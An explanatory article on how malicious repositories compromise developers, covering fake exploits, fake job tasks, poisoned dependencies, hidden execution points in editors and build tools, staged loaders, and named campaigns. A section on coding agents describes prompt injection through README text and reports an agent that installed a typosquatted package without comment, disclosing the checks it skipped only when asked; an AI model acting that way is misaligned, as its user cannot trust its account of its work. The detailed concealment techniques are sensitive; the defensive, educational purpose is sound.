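# Malicious repositories built to compromise developers who clone and run them

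## How a code repository can compromise the person who runs it

A malicious repository is a code project that infects the computer of someone who opens, installs, builds or tests it. Attackers publish these projects on the hosting sites developers ordinarily use, chiefly GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket. They usually don't need a flaw in the victim's software, because developers routinely download and run strangers' code. The two best documented pretexts are fake exploit code, offered to security researchers, and fake job-interview tasks, which groups linked to North Korea send to programmers. AI systems that set up projects for users now run the same kind of code.

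### Repositories, packages and other people's code

A repository contains a project's files and the history of every change to them. An outsider who wants to change someone else's project usually sends a pull request, which asks the owners to merge the change. GitHub's *About repositories* defines cloning as downloading a full copy of a repository, "including all versions of every file and folder". Cloning ordinarily only copies files, and the danger starts when a program on the machine acts on them.

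Most software projects use outside code, called dependencies. A project lists its dependencies in a file, and a package manager reads that file and downloads them from a public registry. JavaScript developers mostly use npm and Python developers mostly use pip. Each dependency can have further dependencies, called transitive dependencies, so a short list can lead to many downloads. According to an older measurement cited in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026), anyone who installs an average npm package implicitly trusts 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

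Developers have good reasons to run a repository's code. A programmer who wants to fix a bug in an open-source library has to build it first and run its tests. Someone comparing two tools tries both. A job candidate receives a half-finished program to complete. Security researchers run proof-of-concept exploits, short programs showing that a known software flaw can be exploited, to check whether their own systems are vulnerable. They download such code every week "without a second thought", according to UT Austin's *The exploit was real. The trap was hiding in its dependencies* (2026), a warning to campus security teams in Texas. Hardly anyone reads the code line by line beforehand. The research that Bagmar and Saraf review found that developers judge dependencies by reputation, and that no mainstream package manager lets them verify a package's authenticity before installing it.

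### What a developer's machine holds

A developer's laptop is worth more to a thief than most laptops because so much else trusts it. DomainTools' *DPRK Contagious Interview* (2026), an analysis of the North Korean interview campaign, lists what the attackers collect:

- browser session tokens, the records that keep a user logged in to a website
- Git credentials and SSH keys, which open code hosts and servers
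- keys to cloud accounts at Amazon, Microsoft and Google
- access tokens for services such as GitHub and Slack, and for the automated systems that build and release software

Session tokens are especially useful to attackers because a copied token often lets them enter an account without the password or the second login factor. DomainTools reports that the attackers often reach a victim's company repositories or cloud systems within minutes. They can profit even faster from cryptocurrency wallets, and nobody can reverse the transfers.

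Attackers also look for publishing rights. Anyone who has the token of a popular package's maintainer can send a new version to everyone who installs the package, so one infected machine can lead to thousands more.

There are few figures on what these machines contain. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials, analysed data from the second wave of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through software packages in late 2025. Its report, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, counts 294,842 occurrences of passwords, keys and tokens on 6,943 compromised machines, representing 33,185 distinct secrets. That averages about 42 occurrences per machine, but the average doesn't describe a typical laptop, because 59% of the machines were servers that build and test code automatically.

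In May 2026 an attacker compromised one GitHub employee's device and used it to clone roughly 3,800 of the company's internal repositories, according to Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached*. The attacker got in through a malicious extension for Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor, but a malicious repository gives an attacker the same foothold.

The payload is the part of an attack that does the harm, and a loader is the small program that fetches it. An infostealer is a payload that copies passwords, keys, browser data and wallets and sends them to the attacker. A remote access trojan, or RAT, lets the attacker control the machine remotely. The RAT that UT Austin describes could run commands, upload files, collect saved passwords and cookies, and read the user's terminal command history.

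Someone inspecting a repository may find only the loader, not the payload. In the fake interview projects that Microsoft (2026) investigated, the only malware in the files was a loader, which fetched further code while the project was running and executed it in memory. A reviewer would have had to spot a few disguised lines, because the rest of the malware was on a server where the attacker could change it at any time.

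### One infection in five steps

In an invented example, a web developer named Ines reads a post on a programming forum. The poster says they built a small dashboard of ferry times but the dates come out wrong, and asks if someone could take a look. The post links to the repository.

| Step | What Ines sees | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Lure | A polite request and a tidy project with screenshots and a few dozen stars, GitHub's marks of approval | The attacker wrote the post and the project, and faked the stars |
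| Clone | A new folder full of files | Git copies the files; none of the project's code has run |
| Setup step | A README file with two commands, one to install the dependencies and one to start the dashboard; she pastes in both | The package manager downloads honest packages, then the second command starts the project's own code with Ines's permissions |
| Hidden execution | The dashboard opens and shows ferry times, with the dates wrong | A file bearing the name of a common library runs too; it contains a loader, which fetches the payload |
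| Theft | Nothing unusual; she fixes the dates and sends in her correction | The payload copies her session tokens, keys and saved passwords to the attacker, and may stay on as a RAT |

Ines made no obvious mistake. She fixed a real bug, and users have little reason to check what else a project did when it works as promised. Her last good chance to check was after cloning the repository and before running the setup step, when none of its code had run. Deleting the folder afterwards would not delete the attacker's copies of her keys, and quite possibly would not remove the payload either. She would have to cancel every credential the machine held.

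Until recently, the hidden code in the example would more likely have run at the first command rather than the second, because npm ran dependencies' scripts as it installed them. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, points out that almost every worm and credential stealer to hit the npm registry since late 2025 ran during installation. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July that npm v12 would run those scripts only if the user allows them. This is a real improvement, but it doesn't protect Ines, who started the dashboard herself. Attackers can also make code run at other times, such as when a developer opens the folder in an editor.

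### A trap, a poisoned project, a bad dependency

Ines's ferry dashboard was built as a trap. Real attackers disguise their traps as whatever developers currently want. *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (The Hacker News, December 2026) described repositories that posed as tools for connecting AI assistants to cryptocurrency exchanges. (An MCP server is a program that gives an AI model access to an outside service.) On Windows, they launched an infostealer and a program that tampers with the clipboard before the assistant had used the tool once. Attackers also buy or fake popularity to make their repositories look established. A new account with little history is some evidence against a project, but a long history is weaker evidence for it, since some attackers publish from stolen accounts.

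In the second case the repository is legitimate and an attacker poisons it later. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers two ways this can happen, through a malicious pull request that the owners accept or through a contributor's stolen account. In June 2026 a self-spreading credential stealer reached 73 of Microsoft's repositories, including some belonging to its Azure cloud service, according to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026). Microsoft said it had reviewed and restored all the repositories it took down. The largest recent count is over 7,600 repositories, which The Hacker News reported in *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories* (2026). Checking a project's reputation is close to useless here, because its stars, age and well-known owner are genuine and predate the attack.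 People who cloned the project before the attack are also exposed once they download its latest changes.

The third case is a repository whose own code is clean but which pulls in a malicious dependency, so someone could read every line of the project and find nothing wrong. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, once relied on an internal package called torchtriton. Bagmar and Saraf recount that an attacker put a package of the same name on the public Python registry, and it stole SSH keys and environment variables, where developers often keep passwords, from anyone who ran the standard install. Robert, a blogger who went through npm's record in July 2026, gives more recent examples. The JavaScript library axios shipped a remote access trojan, and on 17 June attackers compromised 57 packages of a project called Mastra.

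Honest developers sometimes help attackers by accidentally misspelling a dependency's name. Bagmar and Saraf searched GitHub for "tdqm", a misspelling of the popular Python package tqdm that someone has registered as a separate package, and found it in more than 960 dependency lists. The count is rough and includes copies of the same project, but anyone who installs the dependencies on one of these lists gets a package that the developer probably didn't intend to include.

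The three cases can overlap. In the campaign that UT Austin describes, the attackers built the repositories as traps, yet the exploit code in them worked as advertised. The malware was in a dependency of a dependency. Bagmar and Saraf study a variant in which the attacker edits only a project's documentation or configuration, so that the install fetches a package from the wrong server, under the wrong name, or in a version with known vulnerabilities. The repository itself then contains no malicious code. It therefore helps to ask of any incident both whether the project's owner was dishonest and where the harmful code was. Checking the owner reveals little about the code, and a scan of the repository can miss whatever the install brings in.

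### When an agent types the commands

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code to finish a software task. The harness is the program that gives the model tools, sets its permissions and runs its commands. Anthropic's documentation makes the same distinction: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." An agent can chain dozens of actions, choosing each one based on the result of the last, whether or not the user is watching, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Agents started more than 40% of GitHub's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how often agents run strangers' projects, but writing code for a project usually involves running it.

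Agents have a weakness of their own called prompt injection, in which text a model reads gets it to act for someone other than its user. A README, for instance, could contain a paragraph addressed to the agent. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that the available defences try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". It suggests thinking of the model as a "confusable deputy", an assistant with real authority whom an outsider can persuade to misuse that authority.

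The ferry dashboard needs none of this. If Ines had told an agent to get the project running, the agent could have found the same two commands in the README and run them, and the loader would have started as it did for her. This raises the question of which of the five steps depended on a person, and what happens when an agent performs them.

When a developer gives a repository to an agent, the setup step is the part of the attack that changes. The lure usually still has to work on a person, and Zhu and colleagues assume a user who picks the repository, clones it and hands over the task. Cloning works the same way whether a person or an agent does it. Hidden execution and theft don't need anyone's cooperation, so they also work the same way on the same machine with the same permissions. During setup, however, Bagmar and Saraf argue that an "incidental" safeguard has kept unchecked installs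 survivable. Before pressing enter, a developer has a moment in which they may notice a misspelled name or an odd web address. An agent that approves its own commands removes that moment.

This doesn't obviously make things worse overall. A human's quick look was never much of a safeguard, and an agent can read every file in a small project faster than Ines can read the README. But the agent may not do so unless asked. Bagmar and Saraf saw an agent install the misspelled tdqm without comment. When they asked whether it had verified the package, it described in full the checks it had skipped.

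Zhu and colleagues measure how often the payload took effect (the attack success rate) and how often the agent warned the user or refused (the alert rate). A single run can count towards both. For example, an agent may install a package and then report something odd in its closing summary, a pattern known as install-then-flag. Bagmar and Saraf score that as a failure because the warning comes after the install has run.

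## Where a project runs code during opening, installing, building and testing

The ferry dashboard's code ran during Ines's setup step, not during cloning. At several other points, a tool runs a command because a file in the repository lists it. Such a command is called a build hook. Legitimate projects routinely use build hooks, for instance to compile a component for the user's processor, so an attacker who plants one is usually using the tool as its makers intended.

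### Cloning

Git, the program that makes the copy, can run scripts called hooks at certain points, such as before a user records a change. It keeps them in a hidden folder, .git/hooks. Cloning doesn't copy the publisher's hooks folder, so the publisher can't ordinarily plant a hook in someone else's copy.

Bugs in Git are one exception. In May 2024, its maintainers fixed a flaw on Windows and macOS that let a crafted repository run code during cloning if the user also fetched the repositories nested inside it. Updating Git was enough to remove the flaw.

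Attackers can also build a repository that runs a program soon after a developer clones it. A vulnerability report to the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts several open-source editors, describes a project with a second Git repository stored inside it as ordinary files. The inner repository's settings file names a program for Git to launch. Cloning only copies that file. The program starts when someone runs a Git command in the inner folder, and editors constantly run Git commands in the background to show which files have changed. Users can prevent this by setting Git's safe.bareRepository option to "explicit", which makes Git refuse inner repositories of this kind.

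### Opening the folder in an editor

Visual Studio Code (VS Code) can run commands, known as tasks, that a project defines in .vscode/tasks.json. The user normally picks a task from a menu, but Microsoft's *Integrate with External Tools via Tasks* also documents a value, folderOpen, that starts a task when someone opens the folder. Other options in the same file hide the terminal panel, suppress the printed command and close the terminal when the task ends. A developer might want all of these settings for a compiler that runs in the background. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet, compares these tasks to the macros that run automatically in Microsoft Office documents.

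Since version 1.57, released in 2021, VS Code has restricted the task file through a feature called Workspace Trust. According to Microsoft's *Workspace Trust*, a folder the user hasn't trusted stays in Restricted Mode, which disables or limits AI agents, the terminal, tasks, debugging, some of the project's settings, and any extension whose author hasn't declared support for the mode. The terminal is restricted because some shells, the programs that interpret typed commands, load files from the folder they start in. The user can still read and edit all the files. Trusting the folder lifts all the restrictions at once, for that folder and its subfolders.

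For most of the time VS Code has had a trust prompt, the prompt was a large dialog that appeared as soon as a new folder opened, and one click let a folder-open task run. OpenSourceMalware's *DPRK Contagious Interview Malware Weaponizes Microsoft VSCode Tasks* describes how the North Korean interview campaign used this in late 2025. The victim saw the dialog once, and the task then ran every time they opened the project, which also gave the attackers a way back in after a restart.

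Microsoft changed two VS Code defaults in 2026. In version 1.109, released on 4 February, it switched the setting task.allowAutomaticTasks from on to off, according to Microsoft's *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026). Even with the setting off, VS Code asks once whether to allow automatic tasks if a trusted folder contains one and the user hasn't yet made a choice for that folder. In version 1.126, released on 24 June, Microsoft removed the dialog that appeared when a user opened a new folder. New folders now open in Restricted Mode with a banner, and the user can trust them later, as Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.126* (2026) explains. The same release removed a button that trusted the whole parent folder, because users had clicked it by mistake or easily could.

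This is close to the team's first idea. Microsoft (2021) recounts that the designers initially looked for a notice that wouldn't interrupt anyone and later settled on the dialog. With both new defaults, the victim must make two decisions before a folder-open task runs, up from one before February.

The most awkward remaining gap is that Microsoft lets users put the automatic-task setting in a project's own settings as well as in their personal ones, and a project's settings come with the clone. If VS Code honours the value there, as the documentation implies, an attacker can ship a project that turns automatic tasks back on once the user trusts the folder, which would remove the second decision. Users who choose "on" in their personal settings to restore the old behaviour also lose that decision.

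Trusting a workspace also permits more than tasks. Daniel Imms, a member of the VS Code team, wrote that with automatic tasks off, "you'd still be vulnerable if you trust the workspace," in a forum discussion covered in Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (2026). Project settings can contain the path of a program that an extension launches, such as a linter (which checks code for mistakes), and an attacker can point that path at a malicious file. A project can also configure MCP servers, which can start without a further trust prompt once the user trusts the folder, according to Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*.

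A project can also be trusted without the user having considered it. If a user has trusted the folder that holds all their code, VS Code trusts any repository they later clone into it. VS Code automatically trusts some remote and container environments, on the assumption that the user already has reason to trust them. Workspace Trust does not restrain an extension that is itself malicious.

The critics in that discussion argued that people click through the warning, and that its wording, that VS Code "may automatically execute files in this folder", read like boilerplate. Imms replied that "may" was accurate, since the editor can't know what each extension will do, and that at some point users are responsible for what they say they trust. Both sides seem right. The June default helps with the critics' complaint, because a hurried user who ignores the banner now stays protected. It helps less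 when the pretext requires running the project, because someone who tries to open VS Code's terminal to install the dependencies gets another request to trust the folder, and refusing means not doing the task.

Other editors have different protections, so whether a repository's code runs automatically can depend on which editor opens it. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* found that Cursor, an AI code editor that supports the same task files, shipped with Workspace Trust off, so a folder-open task ran without a prompt. Eclipse Theia could run a project's tasks without requiring trust until version 1.69.0, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Arbitrary Command Execution via Untrusted Workspace Task Definitions*. Zed has its own Restricted Mode, which holds back project settings, tasks and debugging configurations, including those written for VS Code. Legitimate vendors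 sometimes have developers turn off this kind of protection. NXP's *Important notes and limitations of MCUXpresso Tasks automation framework* tells engineers who program NXP's chips to start VS Code with Workspace Trust disabled so that the company's tasks can run.

### Installing the dependencies

Workspace Trust applies to the editor. A developer who opens a separate terminal window and types an install command never meets it.

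Every JavaScript package has a package.json file, which can list scripts under names such as preinstall and postinstall, and npm runs them at the corresponding points. Since version 7, npm has hidden the output of dependencies' scripts by default, so the user sees a progress indicator and then a count of packages. Package authors needed these scripts because some packages contain C or C++ components that have to match the user's operating system and processor, and the simplest solution was to compile them, or download a prebuilt copy, during installation.

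Package managers came to run code as part of downloading a package because users usually want the package to work once it is installed. pnpm, an alternative to npm, stopped running dependencies' scripts by default in January 2025, and npm v12 has now done the same. Users will still have to approve scripts for packages that can't work without them, and someone with a dozen scripts to approve may not check them all carefully. The new npm rule is about dependencies, and may not cover scripts in the package.json of a project the user has just cloned. The --ignore-scripts option turns off both kinds during an install, but breaks some packages.

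Python's pip installs a wheel, which is a prebuilt package, mostly by unpacking its files. pip must build a source distribution first, and to do this it runs either the package's setup.py, an ordinary Python program, or the build backend named in the newer pyproject.toml. A project can supply its own backend, so this configuration file can make pip run code from the project itself. pip picks a wheel when a suitable one exists, but an attacker can publish only a source distribution.

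Downloading a source distribution without installing it isn't reliably safe either, because `pip download` may have to run the package's build code to find its dependencies. The option `--only-binary :all:` makes pip accept only wheels for packages from a registry, but installing the cloned project itself still runs the project's build code. Wheels can also contain code that runs when a program imports the package.

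Someone can also misdirect an install without adding any code to the repository. pip's --extra-index-url option makes it search a second server alongside the official registry, and the option can appear in the README's install command or in requirements.txt, the usual list of Python dependencies. pip gives neither server priority and normally installs the highest version it finds, so whoever controls either server can get their package installed by publishing it as version 99. Security researchers call this dependency confusion. In research that Bagmar and Saraf cite, Alex Birsan used it to get code into Apple, Microsoft and other companies by registering public packages under the names of the companies' private ones.

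Reviewers are unlikely to object to the option, because honest projects often use it. Bagmar and Saraf found it in over 5,500 README files and 6,900 requirements.txt files on GitHub, by a rough count that includes copies. PyTorch's extra server alone appears in more than 10,000 requirements files. Another of their test projects redirects pip through a Makefile, which points it to a different configuration file before the install begins, so the install command looks entirely normal.

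Rust's package manager, Cargo, can download packages without running their code, using the command "cargo fetch". But any package may include a build script, a file named build.rs, which Cargo compiles and runs before compiling the package itself. This happens when the user builds the project, runs its tests, or asks Cargo to check the code for errors. The user sees a line with the word "Compiling" and the package name. Rust packages can also contain procedural macros, small programs that run inside the compiler and write code for it. The most widely used Rust editor extension runs both build scripts and procedural macros to offer code completion, so malicious code can run as soon as the user opens a trusted folder. Cargo has no general switch for refusing build scripts.

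A language's tools can be designed to install and build packages without running their code. Go's designers decided that neither fetching nor building a package should execute its code, and Go developers manage without install scripts. The tradeoff is that using components written in other languages is less convenient. Malicious code in a Go program still runs when someone starts the program or runs its tests.

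### Building

Building a project turns its source code into a program that can run. Build tools follow instructions in a project file, which in most languages can contain arbitrary commands.

A C# project in Microsoft's Visual Studio, a separate product from VS Code, has a file ending in .csproj. Developers can add build events to this file, which are commands that run just before or after the build. The North Korean operators who approached security researchers in 2021 used one. Commands can also go in files named Directory.Build.props and Directory.Build.targets, which the build system loads from the project's folder or the folders above it even if the project file doesn't mention them. Visual Studio also runs parts of the build when it loads a project, to work out how to display the code. An attacker can hook into one of those parts so that opening the project runs their commands. The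 only visible sign may be one line in a long build log, or there may be none.

A Makefile lists shell commands in named groups, and the make program runs the group the user asks for. Make normally prints each command as it runs, but the Makefile's author can suppress this with a single character. As a precaution, some users first do a dry run, which prints the commands without executing them. But a Makefile can also call the shell while make is still reading it, for example to look up a version number, and those calls run even in a dry run. For the same reason, "make clean", which people use to delete old build files, can also run unrelated commands.

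Gradle, a common build tool for Java and Android, uses build files that are programs written in Groovy or Kotlin. Gradle runs the build file to determine what the build contains, so even listing the available tasks runs the project's code. Editors also run it when they import a Gradle project. Many projects also include the Gradle wrapper, a small script and program that download the right version of Gradle from an address stored in a text file in the repository. An attacker can change that address to supply a doctored version of Gradle, and a reviewer who reads only the build file won't notice.

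### Testing and starting the project

Running a project's tests runs the code under test, and testing tools also run some files before the first test. pytest, the most popular testing tool for Python, loads any conftest.py file it finds alongside the tests, because developers put shared setup code there. It also has to load the test files to find the tests in them, so even using pytest only to list the tests executes code. The --noconftest option skips the conftest.py files, but many test suites then fail, and the test files still load.

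The general problem is that loading a file also runs code in it. When a Python program imports a file, Python executes every line that isn't inside a function, and JavaScript modules behave the same way. A developer who imports a project's main module just to check that the setup worked therefore runs any code its author put outside a function.

Many configuration files in JavaScript projects are programs. The build tools Vite and webpack, the linter ESLint and the web framework Next.js can all load their settings by executing a JavaScript file. This lets developers choose different settings for a laptop and a server, for instance, but it also means that checking code style can run code from the project, and that starting a preview of a website runs several files before any page appears. Microsoft found that the fake interview repositories it investigated posed as Next.js projects, in which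 a web developer would expect a start command and a long configuration file.

Security scanners can also run a project's code. Snyk's *Visual Studio Code workspace trust* explains that the company's extension may invoke pip, npm, Gradle or Maven to identify a project's dependencies, and so may execute code on the user's computer. Snyk therefore asks for trust before it scans. A developer who wants to scan a project before deciding whether to trust it would need a tool that only reads files.

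Attackers can put malicious code at more than one execution point in the same repository. Trend Micro found compromised repositories with both a malicious VS Code task and disguised JavaScript added to the project's source. A victim who declined to run the task would still have run the JavaScript by starting the program.

### When the payload is somewhere else

At each of these points, the repository needs to contain only a loader, a technique security researchers call staging. The chain that OpenSourceMalware analyzed began with a task whose single command requested a script for the victim's operating system from a web server. That script fetched a second one, which fetched a small JavaScript program and its package list. The JavaScript program requested text from another address and executed whatever it received. This text was the infostealer BeaverTail, which then downloaded a Python backdoor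 wrapped in 64 layers of encoding. Someone reading the repository could have seen only the first command, which contacted a web address chosen to look like a source of VS Code settings.

Besides concealment, this lets the attackers change the payload whenever they like and send different responses to different people. In the same campaign, a value in the web address selected the payload, and OpenSourceMalware counted 11 payloads behind 13 versions of the project. The JavaScript loader also attached a fixed token to its request. A server can use such a token to recognise genuine victims and send everyone else an empty page.

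If the hosting company shuts down the web server, every copy of the loader stops working. Attackers have found places that are harder to shut down. One is the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses, which lets the owner of a domain attach short pieces of free text to its entry. A loader can look up that text and decode it into a command or another address. Company firewalls generally allow these lookups because programs need DNS to connect to almost anything.

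A blockchain is an even more durable place to store the payload's address. Anyone can store a little data in a transaction on a public blockchain such as Ethereum, and any program can read it through public gateways, usually for free. No hosting company can delete the transaction. The attacker can publish a new address in a later transaction from the same account, so the loader can keep finding its payload as defenders shut down servers. Defenders can block the gateways, but legitimate cryptocurrency projects use them too, and attackers often disguise their repositories as such projects.

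Malicious code can also be hidden in a transitive dependency, a package that the project's own dependencies rely on. The repository then contains no loader, only the name of a package that looks legitimate. Many projects include a lock file, which records the exact version of every package and a fingerprint of its contents. The lock file protects users if someone later swaps the contents, but not if the package was already malicious when its fingerprint was recorded. The code in the registry can also differ from the source its author shows on GitHub.

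Suppose Ines had read every file of the ferry dashboard. She would have found a function that requests the timetable from a web address, and if she had opened that address in her browser, she would have seen a timetable. In another file, she would have found a helper that passes one field of the reply to a JavaScript function that executes text as code. That should have worried her, because few legitimate projects need it. It wouldn't have proved that the project was malicious, since some do need it and the server had sent her only harmless text. If the attacker had put the loader in a transitive dependency instead, she would have found nothing odd in the repository and would still have had several hundred packages to read.

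A careful reader can find good reason to reject a project, but finding nothing suspicious doesn't establish that it is safe to run. The reader can identify which commands would run at each stage, and some of them can be disabled.

| Stage | File that decides | Trigger | What the user sees | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | Ordinarily none | Git copies the files | A progress count | Keep Git up to date |
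| Git command after cloning | Settings of a Git repository hidden inside the project | The user or an editor runs Git in that folder | Nothing | Set safe.bareRepository to "explicit" |
| Open in VS Code | .vscode/tasks.json | Folder opens, after the user grants trust and allows automatic tasks | Restricted Mode banner, then an Allow or Disallow prompt; the task can hide its terminal | Stay in Restricted Mode |
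| Work in a trusted folder | .vscode/settings.json, MCP configuration | An extension or server starts | Often nothing | Select "Don't Trust" in the Workspace Trust editor |
| Install with npm | package.json, in the project or a dependency | npm install | A progress indicator | --ignore-scripts; npm v12 holds back dependencies' scripts by default |
| Install with pip | setup.py, or the backend in pyproject.toml | Installing, and sometimes only downloading, a source distribution | A line about building the package | --only-binary :all: for registry packages; no equivalent for the project itself |
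| Build with Cargo | build.rs, procedural macros | Building, checking or testing | "Compiling" and a package name | No general switch; "cargo fetch" only downloads |
| Build in Visual Studio | .csproj, Directory.Build files | Building, and sometimes loading the project | Perhaps a line in the build log | No general switch |
| Build with make | Makefile | Nearly any make command, including a dry run | Printed commands, unless the author suppresses them | None |
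| Build with Gradle | Build file, wrapper files | Any Gradle command, or import into an editor | Progress messages | None |
| Test with pytest | conftest.py, test files | Running or listing tests | A list of tests or results | --noconftest, which covers only part |
| Check or start the program | Source files, JavaScript configuration files | Linting, importing or starting | The program works as promised | None, short of not running it |

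## Fake exploit repositories aimed at security researchers

Attackers target security researchers by publishing exploit code that infects whoever tests it. They do this even though researchers know the risks of build events and install scripts, and many have warned others about them.

### Why exploit code makes a good disguise

A newly discovered flaw in a widely used program usually gets an identifier in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). The program's maker releases a fix, and organisations that use the program have to work out whether they are exposed. Some do this by running a proof-of-concept exploit. Companies that sell vulnerability scanners also want the exploit, because they build their tests from it. *Don’t eat the ChocoPoCs!* (2026), by the security testing company YesWeHack, explains that "every hour counts" when a critical flaw affects many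 systems, because attackers are racing to exploit it.

Researchers may have few exploits to choose from. *Beyond the Surface* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2022), a Leiden University study of exploit code on GitHub, found public exploits there for only about 3% of the flaws catalogued from 2017 to 2021. Unlike curated collections such as Exploit-DB, GitHub doesn't vet the exploits it hosts. A researcher in a hurry may therefore find only one repository, posted the day before by an unknown account. That would be a good reason to avoid most software, but when a flaw has just been announced, legitimate exploits for it are new too.

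Other warning signs are just as unreliable. Antivirus products flag even honest exploits, because an exploit is a program for breaking into computers. An honest exploit may also open a remote connection, give itself administrator rights, or contain a block of unreadable encoded data that it sends to the target. Any of these would be a good reason to delete a web dashboard, but security researchers expect them in an exploit. El Yadmani and colleagues therefore call an exploit malicious only if it contains hostile functions beyond what it needs to exploit the flaw, such as code that attacks the computer of the person running it.

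A fixed internet address in the code can help distinguish a fake exploit from a genuine one. An exploit's author can't know which machine someone will test, so a genuine exploit normally takes the target's address from the user. If the code contacts a fixed address, there should be an innocent explanation, such as downloading a tool it needs.

Researchers are supposed to run unknown exploits on an isolated machine, but YesWeHack argues that this is difficult in practice. Isolated labs take work to maintain, and checking an exploit against realistic configurations often means connecting to real systems on the internet. Even a test in a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running suspicious code, may expose a client's data or reveal which of the client's systems are vulnerable.

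### Strangers who offered to collaborate

*New campaign targeting security researchers* (Weidemann, 2021) disclosed that North Korean government hackers had been approaching people who study software flaws. Weidemann works in Google's Threat Analysis Group, which tracks state-backed attackers. Microsoft published its own findings the same week and called the group ZINC, which it later renamed Diamond Sleet.

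The attackers spent months building a reputation before they sent anyone a file. They invented several researchers and gave them Twitter accounts. From mid-2020, these accounts shared good security posts and promoted one another. Together they had about 2,000 followers, including prominent researchers. The attackers also ran a blog that analysed publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, with guest posts from real researchers who didn't know who ran it.

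The attackers faked at least some of their expertise. In January 2021 they posted a video of what they said was a working exploit for a flaw in Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program. Viewers pointed out that the video was staged. The attackers then used a second account to insist that it was "not a fake video".

A typical approach began with a question about exploit techniques. If the researcher replied, the attackers suggested moving to email or a chat service and working on a flaw together. They then sent a Visual Studio project, in some cases inside an encrypted archive. The project contained source code for an exploit and a malicious program library. In the version Microsoft describes, the attackers disguised the library as Browse.vc.db, a well-known name for a database file in Visual Studio projects, so someone glancing through the folder would probably have ignored it.

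A build event in the project file launched the library, so the researcher only had to build the exploit, not run it. The event's command opened a hidden window and checked that the machine was running 64-bit Windows 10.

The library installed a second library that started whenever the user logged in. The attackers' backdoor contacted their server every 60 seconds, and Microsoft saw operators list the files on a victim's disk, take screenshots and add more tools. Microsoft thinks they were after security research. An unpublished exploit would be valuable to a state hacking group, which could use it before anyone knew there was a flaw to fix.

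Researchers who turned down the project could still be infected through the attackers' blog. Several were infected soon after following a link to it, although their copies of Windows and Chrome were up to date. Microsoft suspected that the page exploited a flaw in Chrome but couldn't prove it.

The Stack's *security researchers targeted* names one of the people who opened the project, Alejandro Caceres, owner of the security company Hyperion Gray. He had used a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside the real one, and no real harm followed. He was angry that the sender had been "vetted by a friend". The attackers had spent months building relationships and had gained genuine references.

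### Forty-nine repositories and four hiding places

The next group put far less work into each victim. Datadog's *Getting a taste of your own medicine* (2024) describes an attacker that the company, which sells monitoring and security software, couldn't link to any known group and labelled MUT-1244, for "mysterious unattributed threat". Datadog found 49 malicious repositories, most of them posing as exploits for known flaws. The attacker used four methods to get the malware to run:

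- Some repositories contained an exploit that probably worked, plus a malicious command in the middle of a 45,000-line "configure" file, a script that prepares a program for compiling.
- Others hid the malicious code inside a file such as a PDF, and the fake exploit extracted and ran it.
- In others, the attacker copied an honest Python exploit and added a function that decoded a block of text, saved it as a script and ran it.
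- The rest listed a malicious npm package among their dependencies.

A careful reader had a decent chance of spotting the Python function added to the exploit itself, but hardly anyone reads a configure file, because it is very long and usually generated by tools.

All four methods delivered the same payload. It mined cryptocurrency, opened a backdoor, and uploaded SSH keys, environment variables and the folder where Amazon's cloud tools keep their credentials. The attacker also distributed it by email. A list left in a public repository contained 2,758 academics' email addresses, collected from research papers. In October 2024, the attacker emailed people on the list about an urgent processor update. The email linked to a page with instructions to paste a command into their terminal.

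Several of the fake exploits were for flaws that were years old, including one with a 2001 identifier, so they didn't depend on urgency. A researcher may be glad to find any exploit for an obscure old flaw. Feedly and Vulnmon, respectable sites that collect information about security flaws, also helped people find the repositories. They automatically listed several whose names contained a CVE identifier. These sites don't vouch for the exploits they list, but a researcher who arrived from one of them could easily have assumed that somebody had checked the exploit.

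The accounts were easier to recognise than the code. Most were created in October or November 2024, had AI-generated profile pictures and no legitimate activity, and starred one another's repositories. Someone who checked who had given the stars, and not only how many there were, might have noticed this.

The attacker's largest haul came from yawpp, a repository presented as a tool for checking whether WordPress usernames and passwords still worked, rather than as an exploit. Such a tool is useful to people with long lists of other people's passwords. When they ran it, the malware copied their lists, and the attacker collected more than 390,000 credentials. Datadog didn't test whether the credentials worked, but it is highly confident that they came from other attackers, who had probably obtained them illegally. *Weaponizing Trust*, a later conference talk on the case listed on InfoconDB,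 describes the credentials as "inadvertently stolen".

Datadog reports hundreds of victims in its summary but dozens in its detailed findings, and says dozens of machines were still infected when it published. It had unusually direct evidence because the attacker had left access tokens in the malware that could be used to list and download the stolen files. Datadog also confirmed that some victims had cloned and run the repositories.

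### An archive with no exploit in it

WebRAT is malware that first spread in early 2025, disguised as cheats for games such as Roblox and Counter-Strike. By September 2025 its operators were also disguising it as exploit code, according to *From cheats to exploits*, published on Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky. Kaspersky lists 15 repositories, advertised as exploits for a total of ten different flaws. Real exploits were already public for only some of those flaws.

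The operators took the most care with the descriptions. Each covered the flaw, the affected systems, how to install and use the exploit, and how to reduce the risk. The descriptions shared a structure and gave nearly identical advice, which led Kaspersky to conclude that a machine had written them. A few years ago, a detailed and well-organised description was some evidence that its author had spent time on the flaw, but an attacker can now produce one for every new CVE with almost no effort.

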